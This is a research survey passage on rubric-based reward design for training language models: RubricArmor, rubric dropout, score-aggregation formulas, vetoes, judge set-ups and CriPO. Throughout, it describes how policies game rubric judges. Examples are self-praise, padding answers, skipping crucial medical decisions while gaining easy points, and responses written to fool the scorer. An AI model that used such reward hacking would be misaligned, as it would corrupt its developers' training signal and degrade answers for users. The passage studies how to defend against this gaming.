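The researchers tested the finished rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. The table shows the share of pairs in which the better response received the higher rubric score, for five of the nine test sets and for the average of all nine.

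| Source of the rubric | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics (JudgeBench) | Chat | Difficult chat | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model given only the prompt | 62.0% | 53.7% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Xu and colleagues' trained writer | 58.3% | 58.7% | 70.0% | 68.1% | 78.3% | 68.5% |
| Chasing the Tail | 72.4% | 68.1% | 76.7% | 66.5% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 74.0% | 67.1% | 83.3% | 68.5% | 78.7% | 77.1% |

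RubricArmor has the best average, but its advantage over the basic rubrics is largest on tasks where answers can be right or wrong. On the two chat sets it gains only about 4 points, and Xu and colleagues' much smaller rubric writer, trained on human preferences, does nearly as well. An attacker can easily write a math answer with a fatal error. It's harder to write a toast that everyone would agree is a serious failure, and the checking model has instructions not to reject valid alternatives. The loop would probably catch an insulting toast but miss one made entirely of greeting-card phrases.

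Writing out the attack was important. In one variation, the attacker only described possible faults, and the repair model fixed them without further checks. The average fell to 71.7%, and accuracy on difficult chat fell to 69.1%, below the basic rubric's 74.7%. *Rubric Armor* suggests that repairing imaginary faults can make a rubric penalise good responses. In another variation, the attacker wrote a response that satisfied the rubric but did not try to make it bad, and the average was 72.8%.

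On JudgeBench, the repairs raised the average number of criteria only from 4.4 to 4.7. The process stopped early for more than half of the prompts. Because the cost levels off after the third round, many of them probably stopped at that point with their original rubric unchanged. Those rubrics may already have been sound, or the attacker may have missed their flaws.

The researchers also trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor's rubrics led to the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with the basic rubrics, 31.9% with Chasing the Tail and 33.6% with RubricArmor. Without the correction, Chasing the Tail was slightly ahead, so RubricArmor's advantage doesn't come from longer answers. But some differences are tiny. For Qwen3-4B, the corrected win rate was 42.4% with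 RubricArmor and 42.2% with a simple checklist method.

None of these tests tracks gaming during training, which could be done, for example, by having a stronger judge score the same responses. The paper calls its evidence on this point indirect.

The attacks also leave out an important kind of gaming, in which a policy earns a high reward without meeting every criterion. An attack succeeds only if it meets them all. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medical policies missed the crucial decision and made up for it with easy points on other criteria. This would still work after the repairs, because RubricArmor gives all criteria equal weight and rewards the share that a response meets.

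### Scoring a random subset of criteria

A rubric repaired before training still stays the same throughout it, so the policy has thousands of attempts to find the remaining loopholes. Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang and colleagues at Scale AI, keeps the rubric's wording but randomly removes a fraction $f$ of the criteria from the reward at each step, always leaving at least three.

Suppose a policy has learned to open every answer with a bulleted summary because the judge then credits the answer for being well organised. With a fixed rubric, this raises the score every time. If the program drops half the criteria at random, the summary raises the score only about half the time.

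Within a step, the program must score all responses to a prompt on the same subset of criteria, or their scores wouldn't be comparable. The judge still assesses every criterion in a single call, and the program ignores the results for criteria outside the subset, so the method requires no extra judging. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

On average, dropout reduces every criterion's influence by the same proportion, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that out. What dropout adds is noise. If the program drops each criterion independently, the variance it adds to response $i$'s advantage, before that division, is

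$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_{k,i}$ is the difference between the response's score on that criterion and the group's average. Suppose one toast leads its group because of a single criterion with a weight of 3, and another has an equal lead spread over three criteria with a weight of 1 each. The variance is three times as large for the first toast. Training should therefore be slower to reinforce a trick that exploits one criterion than an improvement that helps with many.

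Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation. It also implies that dropout would do little to counter self-praise if self-praise makes the judge more generous on every criterion, because the benefit would then be spread widely too.

The experiments used the same setup in which GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell. The table shows Claude's average scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

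| Policy | Test | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The improvement on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, is fairly convincing because it appears at every model size. The medical results are much weaker. When the researchers repeated the run in which Qwen3-4B scored 26.2, it scored 23.1, almost exactly its score without dropout. Most of the other settings had only one run, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be noise.

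Dropout mainly preserves quality late in training and doesn't raise the best score much. For the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, the highest score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. A developer who stopped the run without dropout at its peak would have done about as well, though identifying the peak requires a better judge or some other warning sign. On ResearchQA, the same model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

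The best fraction of criteria to drop is also uncertain. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.2 without dropout, 28.7 with 20% of the criteria dropped, 29.2 with 30%, 28.5 with 40%, 30.1 with 50% and 27.7 with 60%. Dropping 60% may have done worse than no dropout because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

Random removal works less well when several criteria test nearly the same thing. If each of two duplicates has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit. This scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of model size and subject. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two runs of each method, and in the earlier runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points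 higher.

One of the training rubrics they print shows why such repetition is common and why dropout is only a partial fix. The user asks only at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The rubric's 16 criteria include a brief, direct statement of the age range, but also a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and two uses each of two synonyms for the injury. Randomly dropping half of these criteria still leaves a policy with good reason to pad its answer, whereas a person who read the rubric would delete most of them.

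The researchers also tested the opposite approach, which gives more weight to criteria on which responses in a group score differently. In medicine it scored 27.0, lower than the ordinary run. They suggest that the policy may be learning to game those criteria. This result also comes from a single run, but it is a reason for caution about systems like *DR Tulu*, which keeps the added criteria with the most varied scores.

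Dropout could also weaken the other defences. If a rubric bans self-praise and the program drops half the criteria, the ban is missing about half the time, and a toast containing self-praise can then score well. Yang and colleagues mention exempting certain criteria from dropout but haven't tested it. A developer who used both methods would probably want to exempt the prohibitions.

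## Combining criterion scores into one reward

After the judge scores a response on each criterion, the training program combines the scores into one reward. The formula it uses can determine which of two responses the policy learns to imitate, even when everyone agrees on the scores.

Suppose a user wants a condolence note for a friend whose mother, Margaret, has died. Note A is 120 words long. It mentions Margaret's death, offers to bring dinner on Thursday, and ends with a line describing the note as a heartfelt message for a difficult time. Note B mentions the death in 50 words and offers nothing specific.

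| Criterion | Weight | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the loss | 5 | Met | Met |
| Offers specific help | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Stays under 80 words | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Must not praise itself | Varies | Violated | Respected |

### Weighted sums

The usual rule adds up the weights of the criteria a response meets and divides by the total weight. Gunjal and colleagues write it as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

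where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Without the prohibition, note A earns (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8 and note B earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. The division puts prompts with long and short rubrics on the same scale.

Criterion weights can come from the rubric's designers, preference data, correlations among the criteria, or adjustment during training (*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, 2026). Gunjal and colleagues assigned weights by hand according to each criterion's label, with 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall. They therefore didn't train with the weights printed in their bicarbonate rubric, which range from 5 to −1.

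If the judge returns a graded score instead of a yes or no, a criterion's real influence can differ from its weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that a judge may correctly score good responses above bad ones on two criteria but separate them much more widely on one. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to notes that name the loss and 0.1 to those that don't, but 0.6 to notes that offer help and 0.5 to those that don't. With weights of 5 and 3, naming the loss moves the total by 5 × 0.8 = 4 points and offering help moves it by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, a ratio of about 13 to 1 instead of 5 to 3. The paper proposes transforming each score before adding it to the total. Fitting the weights to examples, as OpenAI did for its rule-based rewards, can also correct the imbalance.

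The exact weights may matter less than the effort put into choosing them would suggest. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's rulings fixed and changed only how the rulings were combined. Neither different weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently made the scores more accurate. One change of weights raised accuracy by 0.27 percentage points with one judge and not at all with another. But the paper tested evaluation, not training. Weights matter most when responses are close in quality (with equal weights, notes A and B would tie at 2/3), and close calls are probably common in training, where all the responses come from the same policy.

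### Prohibitions with signed weights

A prohibition can enter the sum as credit for good behaviour or as a penalty for bad behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues give credit. In their formula, a prohibition has a negative weight, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds what criterion $k$ describes:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

*Autorubric* and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtract a penalty instead, divide by the positive weights only, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1:

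$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}\right)$$

The table applies both formulas to the two notes and to a blank reply, which stays under 80 words and doesn't praise itself.

| Rule | Size of the prohibition's weight | Note A | Note B | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for compliance | 1 | 8/11 | 8/11 | 3/11 |
| Credit for compliance | 2 | 8/12 | 9/12 | 4/12 |
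| Penalty for violation | 1 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 2/10 |
| Penalty for violation | 2 | 6/10 | 7/10 | 2/10 |

Note A leads by one point on the positive criteria, so a prohibition with a weight of 1 produces a tie, and a weight of 2 puts note B ahead. Giving credit for respecting the prohibition scores the blank reply higher than it should, but it adds the same amount to every note that respects the prohibition, so it doesn't change the order.

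The formulas do differ when penalties outweigh credit. Suppose the prohibition has a weight of 3, and two further notes both praise themselves. One meets only the criterion of being under 80 words, and the other meets none. The penalty formula gives them −0.1 and −0.3, but the cut-off raises both to 0, so the policy can't learn that one is better. The credit formula gives them 2/13 and 0.

Positive criteria can also outweigh a prohibition that has a low weight. If note A were shorter, it would meet all three positive criteria and would then beat note B despite a prohibition with a weight of 2. To guarantee that a self-praising note earns nothing under the penalty formula, the prohibition needs a weight of 10, equal to the other criteria combined.

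*Autorubric* has a separate rule for a rubric that contains only prohibitions. The score starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the weight of the prohibitions the response violates. Without this rule, the formula would divide by zero.

Gunjal and colleagues word pitfalls positively, so a response also earns credit for avoiding them, and they weight these criteria heavily. If naming the loss is essential, offering help is important and the word limit is optional, note A earns 1.7/2.9 = 0.59 and note B earns 2.2/2.9 = 0.76. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula allows negative weights, but every weight in their data was positive, so their experiments didn't test negative ones.

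### Vetoes and criteria that depend on each other

A veto makes the prohibition absolute:

$$R = \left(\prod_{k \in V} v_k\right) \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $V$ is the set of critical criteria, and $v_k$ is 1 if the response satisfies critical criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. Note A gets 0, and note B keeps its 0.7. Huang and colleagues use this rule for the tricks they banned in Rubicon.

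*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li et al., 2026) applies a veto when training a model to answer questions about images. A confirmed pitfall, such as describing an object that isn't in the picture, cancels the credit for the other criteria and for the final answer. The veto doesn't apply if the judge's reply never arrives or the program can't read it, which is sensible because a server fault could otherwise cancel the reward for a perfect answer.

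Failing to do something essential can also trigger a veto. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, also about images, divides criteria into essential and additional ones. A response gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more. If mentioning the loss were essential, a short note that offered dinner but didn't mention Margaret's death would get 0, instead of the 0.5 it would get from a plain weighted sum. Repetition loops and mixed languages also reduce the reward to zero.

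Before applying this veto, the system spreads out the group's scores on each criterion, because a transcription with one mistake and another with ten may both score above 0.9. When every response passes a set threshold on a criterion, the best score becomes 1 and the worst becomes 0.5. As the formulas stand, the veto can then give zero reward to a response that is only slightly worse than another. Suppose a group has two responses that both pass the threshold on two essential criteria, one scoring 0.98 on each and the other 0.97. The second response drops to 0.5 on both criteria, which counts as only partly satisfying them, so its reward is zero.

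Vetoes also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose note B ended with "I hope these words bring you a little comfort" and the judge mistook this for self-praise. The note's reward would fall from 9/12 to 7/12 with credit for compliance and a weight of 2, but from 0.7 to 0 under a veto. Each additional veto adds to the risk. If a rubric has five essential criteria and the judge wrongly fails a perfect response on each of them 5% of the time, independently, about 23% of perfect responses will receive a reward of 0. A developer would do best to keep vetoes for criteria the judge rarely gets wrong.

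*RUBAS* (2026), which covers the safety of agents that use tools, limits how much breaking a strict criterion lowers the reward. It groups criteria into dimensions, averages the scores within each dimension, and then takes a weighted average of the dimensions. Breaking a strict criterion gives a penalty score only to the dimension that contains it. For the condolence notes, one dimension could cover content (the loss and the offer) and another style (the word limit and the strict ban on self-praise). If the penalty score is 0 and the dimensions count equally, note A gets 0.5 and note B gets 0.81. If content counts three times as much as style, note A scores higher despite the violation, with 0.75 to note B's 0.72.

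Another rule between a sum and a veto gives credit for a group of criteria only if the response meets all of them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this rule undid some of the harm from training on medical rubrics. It suits requirements that are useful only together, such as recognising an emergency and saying what to do about it. It would be a poor choice for the condolence rubric, because a note can be kind without offering help. If naming the loss and offering help formed one item worth 8 points, note B's score would fall to 0.2.

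Some criteria depend on others without forming a natural group. Suppose the rubric also rewards a personal memory of the person who died. A plain sum would still give that credit to a note that recalled the wrong person. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of the dependencies in each rubric and adjusts each criterion's score based on the ones it depends on before taking the weighted sum. The graph can also be wrong, though, and a rubric writer can often fix a simple dependency by rewording the criterion, for example to "recalls something about Margaret".

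### Diminishing credit

Huang and colleagues treat the plain weighted sum as a baseline and list three refinements besides the veto: saturation, interactions between pairs of criteria, and reshaping the final score. They describe these only in words, but simple formulas can show how each would work.

Saturation means that a response earns less and less for doing more of the same thing. Suppose a longer condolence rubric has separate criteria, worth 3 points each, for offering meals, lifts, childcare, shopping and help with paperwork. A note that offered all five would earn 15 points for them, three times as much as for mentioning that Margaret had died. If each further offer is worth half as much as the one before, $n$ offers earn

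$$3\,(2 - 2^{1-n})$$

points. One offer still earns 3, but two earn 4.5 and five earn about 5.8. The policy then has little reason to turn a condolence note into a list of household services.

A single yes/no criterion is already saturated, because a response that offers help twice earns no more than one that offers it once. Repeating the same quality can earn extra reward when scores are graded or when a rubric splits one quality into many criteria, as medical rubrics often do. A saturation formula doesn't identify which criteria overlap, so someone has to decide which ones belong together.

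An interaction adds a term such as $w_{kl}\,s_k s_l$ to the reward, where $s_k$ and $s_l$ are the scores on criteria $k$ and $l$. Such a term could reward a funny memory only in a note that also acknowledges the death. Interactions quickly become hard to manage as the number of criteria grows, since 4 criteria form 6 pairs and 20 form 190.

Huang and colleagues reshape the total reward to magnify differences between high-scoring responses. Squaring the reward, for example, widens the gap between scores of 0.8 and 0.7 from 0.10 to 0.15, but narrows the gap between 0.3 and 0.2 from 0.10 to 0.05. This fits Zhang and colleagues' argument that reward accuracy matters most among the best responses, but reshaping also magnifies the judge's mistakes about those responses.

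### One overall score from the judge

The training program can also leave the weighing to the judge. Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation and this alternative implicit aggregation. The judge reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives one mark from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1:

$$r = f_\phi(x, \hat y, \{d_j\})$$

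Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat y$ the response, $\{d_j\}$ the rubric's criteria, and $f_\phi$ the judge. Nobody can calculate the two notes' scores in advance. One judge might give note A an 8 for its offer of dinner, and another a 3 because praising one's own condolences is grotesque.

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the overall score beat the fixed weighted sum. They describe fixed weights as hard to tune and sometimes brittle, but they tried only one set. The judge also assessed each criterion separately for the weighted sum but read them all together for the overall score, so the result can't show how much of the advantage came from letting the judge weigh the criteria.

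They also trained models with parts of the rubrics removed and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All criteria | 37.2% |
| Without pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Without importance labels | 38.8% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

The less important criteria seem to be worth keeping, since removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points. The labels apparently weren't needed, but the 1.6-point gain from dropping them doesn't establish that they did harm, because it is hardly larger than the 1.3-point difference between two apparently identical runs.

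Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models have trouble writing good ones because this requires predicting a policy's mistakes. Their main medical collection also has only about one pitfall criterion per question. The result is weak evidence against a ban on self-praise, which targets a trick that developers have already seen.

A later medical project got mixed results from the same comparison. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares models after 200 training steps on two versions of HealthBench, with and without a correction for length.

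| Reward | Hard | Hard, corrected for length | Professional | Professional, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.19 | 3.82 | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| One overall score | 50.50 | 31.94 | 64.07 | 53.45 |

The weighted sum won on the raw scores, unlike in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, but lost badly after the correction. The answers trained on it had grown to about twice the length. They met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, compared with 72.9% for the answers trained on an overall score. The report's tentative explanation is that a judge stops raising its overall score when more detail no longer improves its impression of the answer, whereas a weighted sum rewards every criterion met. If so, the overall score saturates without anyone having to choose a curve. The developers chose the overall score for their model.

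This agrees with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where a single score for the whole list also did less damage to medical answers. Both results come from medicine, where rubrics mostly reward including things. A weighted sum doesn't always encourage padding. In *Autorubric*'s demonstration, which trained a small model to follow complex instructions, average response length on the validation prompts fell from 1,097 to 733 tokens at the best checkpoint. Experts had written about seven criteria for each of those prompts. Quality improved modestly. The average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on the same prompts that the researchers used to pick the checkpoint, and a second judge found a smaller gain that could easily be due to chance.

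### What the overall score hides

A weighted sum shows that note A earned 0.8 by meeting the criteria worth 5 and 3 points. If the judge instead gives the note a single overall score of 7, the developer can't tell whether the self-praise lowered the score. The developer can ask the judge for an explanation, but *Autorubric* cautions that a model's explanations are rationalisations written after the fact.

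The difference also affects how easily a developer can correct the reward. If notes like A are winning, a developer using a weighted sum can raise the prohibition's weight from 1 to 2 and recompute the saved rewards without calling the judge again. With an overall score, the developer has to reword the instructions and rerun the judge, and the new wording may not have the intended effect. Outsiders face a similar problem with Kimi K2, because Moonshot doesn't disclose how its critic weighs the rubrics.

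Separate rulings help developers find the criteria that a judge handles badly. In *Autorubric*'s test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A developer who saw only overall marks might never notice this weakness. In the instruction-following run, separate rulings showed that style, phrasing and format improved most, while some factual criteria remained unsolved.

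They can also guide revisions outside reinforcement learning. In another *Autorubric* demonstration, a language model rewrote an AI peer reviewer's instructions using the criteria that some of its reviews had failed. One revision raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.85, similar to the 0.82 achieved with expert-written instructions.

The judge can give both an overall mark for training and a separate ruling on each criterion for the developer to inspect. The rulings won't fully explain the mark, but they should reveal obvious problems, such as high marks for notes that violate the ban on self-praise. Weng and colleagues used both the overall mark and the separate rulings in the reward.

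### Counting wins

In pairwise judging, a response's reward can be its share of wins. For a group of $G$ responses, response $i$ gets

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of comparisons } i \text{ wins}}{G - 1}$$

Suppose the policy writes notes A and B and two others, C and D. Four notes form six pairs, and each note takes part in three comparisons. If B beats all the others, A beats C and D, and C beats D, the rewards are 1 for B, 2/3 for A, 1/3 for C and 0 for D. If the judge compares each pair in both orders, it makes 12 comparisons.

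Counting wins means the developer doesn't have to choose weights, but D gets 0 whether it is slightly worse than C or addressed to the wrong family. The judge's choices may also be inconsistent. It might prefer A to B because A offers dinner, B to C because B is shorter, and C to A because C is more sincere. If all three beat D, each wins two of its three comparisons and gets the same reward, 2/3.

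The judge may also prefer note A despite the prohibition on self-praise. A program could apply a veto afterwards and set A's reward to 0, but B's win over A would still count towards B's reward. Removing A before the comparisons avoids this and leaves only three pairs to judge. Comparing against a single reference response, as the Open Rubric System does, also reduces the number of pairs to three.

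### Judging criteria together or separately

A developer who wants a ruling on every criterion can ask the judge about one criterion at a time or show it the whole rubric and ask for a list of rulings. Either way, a program can weight and add the rulings, so this choice is separate from the choice between a weighted sum and an overall score. Judging a note on the four condolence criteria takes four calls if the judge considers them separately and one if it considers them together.

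*Autorubric* makes a separate call for each criterion by default, to keep the judge from confusing them and to reduce halo effects, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. If a note describes Margaret beautifully, the judge may accept "let me know if you need anything" as a specific offer of help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) favours separate judgements for the same reason, citing research on human raters that goes back to 1920.

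*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) states the ideal precisely. If $M(c,R)[r]$ is the judge's ruling on criterion $r$ when it reads conversation $c$ with rubric $R$, then

$$M(c,R)[r] = M(c,R')[r]$$

for any two rubrics $R$ and $R'$ that contain $r$. Adding a word limit to the condolence rubric shouldn't change whether the note offers specific help. Separate calls guarantee this apart from random variation, because the judge never sees the other criteria. But a judge can be consistent and still wrong.

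The evidence on accuracy doesn't favour separate calls. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested 12 judges in multiple languages and measured accuracy with macro-F1, which weights each possible verdict equally. Separate calls scored 3.0 points lower than joint calls when the judges had to give reasons, but only 0.2 points lower when they didn't. Asking for reasons raised the score by 1.4 points in joint calls and lowered it by 1.5 points in separate calls.

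The worst of these combinations is also common. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) surveys how researchers use judges for open-ended tasks and describes a typical set-up in which the judge considers each criterion alone, writes a critique and then answers true or false. *Autorubric* also requires an explanation with every judgment.

But the averages in *PRIMEAPE* hide a lot of variation. The benefit of reasons in joint calls came largely from three weak judges that often failed to return a valid ruling, and six of the other nine did worse with reasons. In separate calls, asking for reasons lowered the score for truthfulness by 4.6 points but made almost no difference for naturalness or overall quality, the criteria that depend most on taste. A developer who asks for reasons to learn why note A failed may therefore lose little accuracy on questions of style.

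Judges also differ in how well they handle a whole rubric at once. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that can read images, GPT-5 performed better when it saw all the criteria together, with instructions not to let its judgement of one influence the others. *Autorubric* argues for separate calls mainly from earlier research, and its own tests are inconclusive. A developer could have people label a few hundred responses, then use those labels to test both methods with the chosen judge. If the two are about equally accurate, the developer could choose joint calls because they are cheaper.

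### Adding program checks

Counting should be left to a program, which can do it exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* has the judge score only the criteria that have no exact target. For the others, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares that value with the target. The model doesn't see the target, so it can't copy it.

This could also partly automate the first condolence criterion. The model would extract the name of the person who died, without being told the expected answer, and the program would check that the name was Margaret. The researchers forbid asking a model whether a complicated statement is true and then having a program check for a "yes", because the model would still be making the judgement.

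The scoring model was tested on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 bad ones of four kinds. The last four columns show how often the model wrongly gave credit to bad responses.

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
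| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Program checks made no real difference on ordinary responses, so a routine accuracy test would have missed their value. They helped with the kind of responses a policy might learn to write to exploit the scorer. On responses written to fool the scorer, the full method still wrongly gave credit on 21.4% of the criteria with exact targets and 13.7% of the judged ones. The program compares values exactly, but the model that extracts them can make mistakes. Counting the words in a condolence note is safer because it needs no extraction.

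Models trained with the whole method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for correct final answers. All the tasks involved images, mostly mathematics, charts and documents, so these gains are weak evidence that the method would help with writing.

Tian and colleagues add the two kinds of score together:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{ans}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{rub}}$$

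$R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not, $R_{\text{rub}}$ is the weighted rubric score, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A language model decides whether the answer matches the reference, so even $R_{\text{ans}}$ depends on a model's judgment. An equal split makes sense when the user mainly wants the answer, but it could badly distort the reward for a subjective task. If the word limit, the least important positive criterion in the condolence rubric, were moved out of the rubric and used as $R_{\text{ans}}$, it would count for half the reward. Note A would then get 0.5 and note B would get 0.81, before any penalty for self-praise.

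In their experiments, a model trained only on final answers averaged 66.25 on tests of general knowledge and academic reasoning. Adding the rubric score raised this to 67.74. The rubric may not account for the entire gain, because the answer-only model also trained with larger batches.

A further version reached 68.04 by keeping the criteria separate for longer. The judge quotes the sentence that supports each ruling, and credit for that criterion applies only to the text up to the end of that sentence. In note A, the credit for naming Margaret's death would stop at the sentence that names her, whereas ordinary GRPO would spread it over the whole note, including the self-praise at the end. The 0.30-point gain is small and also reflects a change in how the method standardises each criterion's scores.

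## How combined scores steer training when criteria conflict

The combined reward doesn't show which criteria a response met, so group-relative training can discourage something the rubric asks for. For example, suppose the policy writes four notes that are scored on the condolence rubric without its ban on self-praise. Three name the loss in under 80 words but offer no specific help. The fourth offers to bring dinner on Thursday, but it exceeds the word limit and doesn't mention Margaret's death.

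| | Names the loss (5) | Offers specific help (3) | Under 80 words (2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes 1 to 3 | Met | Not met | Met | 0.7 | +0.58 |
| Note 4 | Not met | Met | Not met | 0.3 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.6, so note 4 gets a strongly negative advantage. GRPO applies it to every token in the note, which makes the offer of dinner less likely along with the rambling.

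One group doesn't decide what the policy learns. If a later group contains a 120-word note that names the loss and offers dinner, that note scores 0.8, and the update may well favour the offer. What matters is which other criteria the helpful notes tend to meet or miss. The definition of the advantage implies that the advantages of all the responses that meet criterion $j$ add up to

$$\frac{G}{\sigma_R}\Bigl(w_j \operatorname{Var}(c_j) + \sum_{k \neq j} w_k \operatorname{Cov}(c_j, c_k)\Bigr)$$

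where $G$ is the size of the group, $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of its rewards, $w_j$ the criterion's share of the total weight, and $c_j$ its yes/no scores. The first term is positive whenever some responses meet the criterion and others don't. The second is negative when the responses that meet it tend to miss other criteria. Note 4 earns three points for its offer but misses criteria worth seven, so the total is negative.

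In a small group, this can happen to a minor criterion by chance, and later groups will tend to correct it. It will happen more often to a criterion that conflicts with others. For example, a specific offer takes up words, which makes it harder to stay within a word limit. The policy may then stop making offers before it learns to fit one into a short note.

### Suppressed criteria

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CriPO*, call these suppressed criteria and measure how common they are. They count a criterion as suppressed if the responses that meet it have a negative total advantage, or a total of zero when no more than half the group meets it. When they trained Qwen3-4B on the medical prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*, with eight responses to each, more than 25% of prompts had a suppressed criterion at every stage of training, and those prompts averaged a little over 1.2 each. In science,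 only 5.7% to 8.1% of prompts had one, across two model sizes. The medical result doesn't depend much on the choice of judge, since three judges put the share at between 25% and 34% for a sample of 64 prompts.

An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation*, reported much higher figures, with suppressed criteria in over 57% of medical prompts and an average of 1.8. The definition barely changed between the versions, and the small change should have raised the count, so something else in the set-up probably explains the drop. The lower figures are safer to use because they come with more checks.

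Criteria that none of the responses meet are far more common. They appeared in 70% to 92% of prompts, depending on the model, subject and stage of training, with two to four in each affected prompt. Xia and colleagues propose a method, CriPO, to fix both problems.

To protect a suppressed criterion, CriPO has to find the words that met it. It shows the policy a below-average response, such as note 4, with an instruction to remove whatever satisfies the criterion. CriPO then computes the probability that the policy, under this instruction, would give to each token of the original note, without having the policy write the revision. Tokens with a probability below 10%, such as "dinner" and "Thursday", are presumably the ones the policy would have cut.

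CriPO then changes the advantage of only those tokens. If above-average responses also meet each of the suppressed criteria, it sets the tokens' advantage to 0, so the update neither encourages nor discourages them. Otherwise it sets the advantage to +0.1. None of the above-average notes offers help, so "dinner" would get +0.1 while the rest of note 4 kept its −1.73. CriPO corrects at most ten tokens in a response and skips responses longer than 2,048 tokens.

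CriPO's token selection is imprecise. Of 8,497 tokens it selected in medical responses, 44.3% were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, and only 21.5% were content words such as "liver" or "therapy". Xia and colleagues argue that protecting the formatting preserves the structure of the relevant passages, which may be partly true. The selection still seems to matter, since choosing tokens at random in the earlier version lowered the average test score from 68.9 to 64.9.

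When no response meets certain criteria, CriPO takes the best response in the group and tells the policy to revise it to satisfy up to three of them. Training then moves the policy's token probabilities when it sees only the user's prompt towards its probabilities when it is given that instruction, again without the policy writing the revision. For the condolence notes, this could introduce an offer of help even if none of the four contained one.

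On five medical and science tests, CriPO raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 64.2 to 72.4, compared with 69.1 for ordinary GRPO. The gain over GRPO reflects both repairs. Training took about 7% longer on average across the main runs. Correcting the suppressed tokens only modestly reduced the share of medical test prompts with a suppressed criterion, from 25.1% to 22.7%.

Restoring a suppressed criterion isn't always desirable. If a developer gives more weight to keeping a note short than to including an offer of help, the policy should drop the offer when it can't do both. Correcting the advantage partly overrides that weighting. In medicine, the correction made responses clearly longer. Xia and colleagues interpret the extra length as richer content because the rewards rose too. But their tests comparing the methods also use rubrics, and medical policies trained on rubrics have earned higher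 rubric scores while giving worse advice. Comparing the answers without a rubric would help settle whether the longer responses are better.

### Normalising each criterion separately

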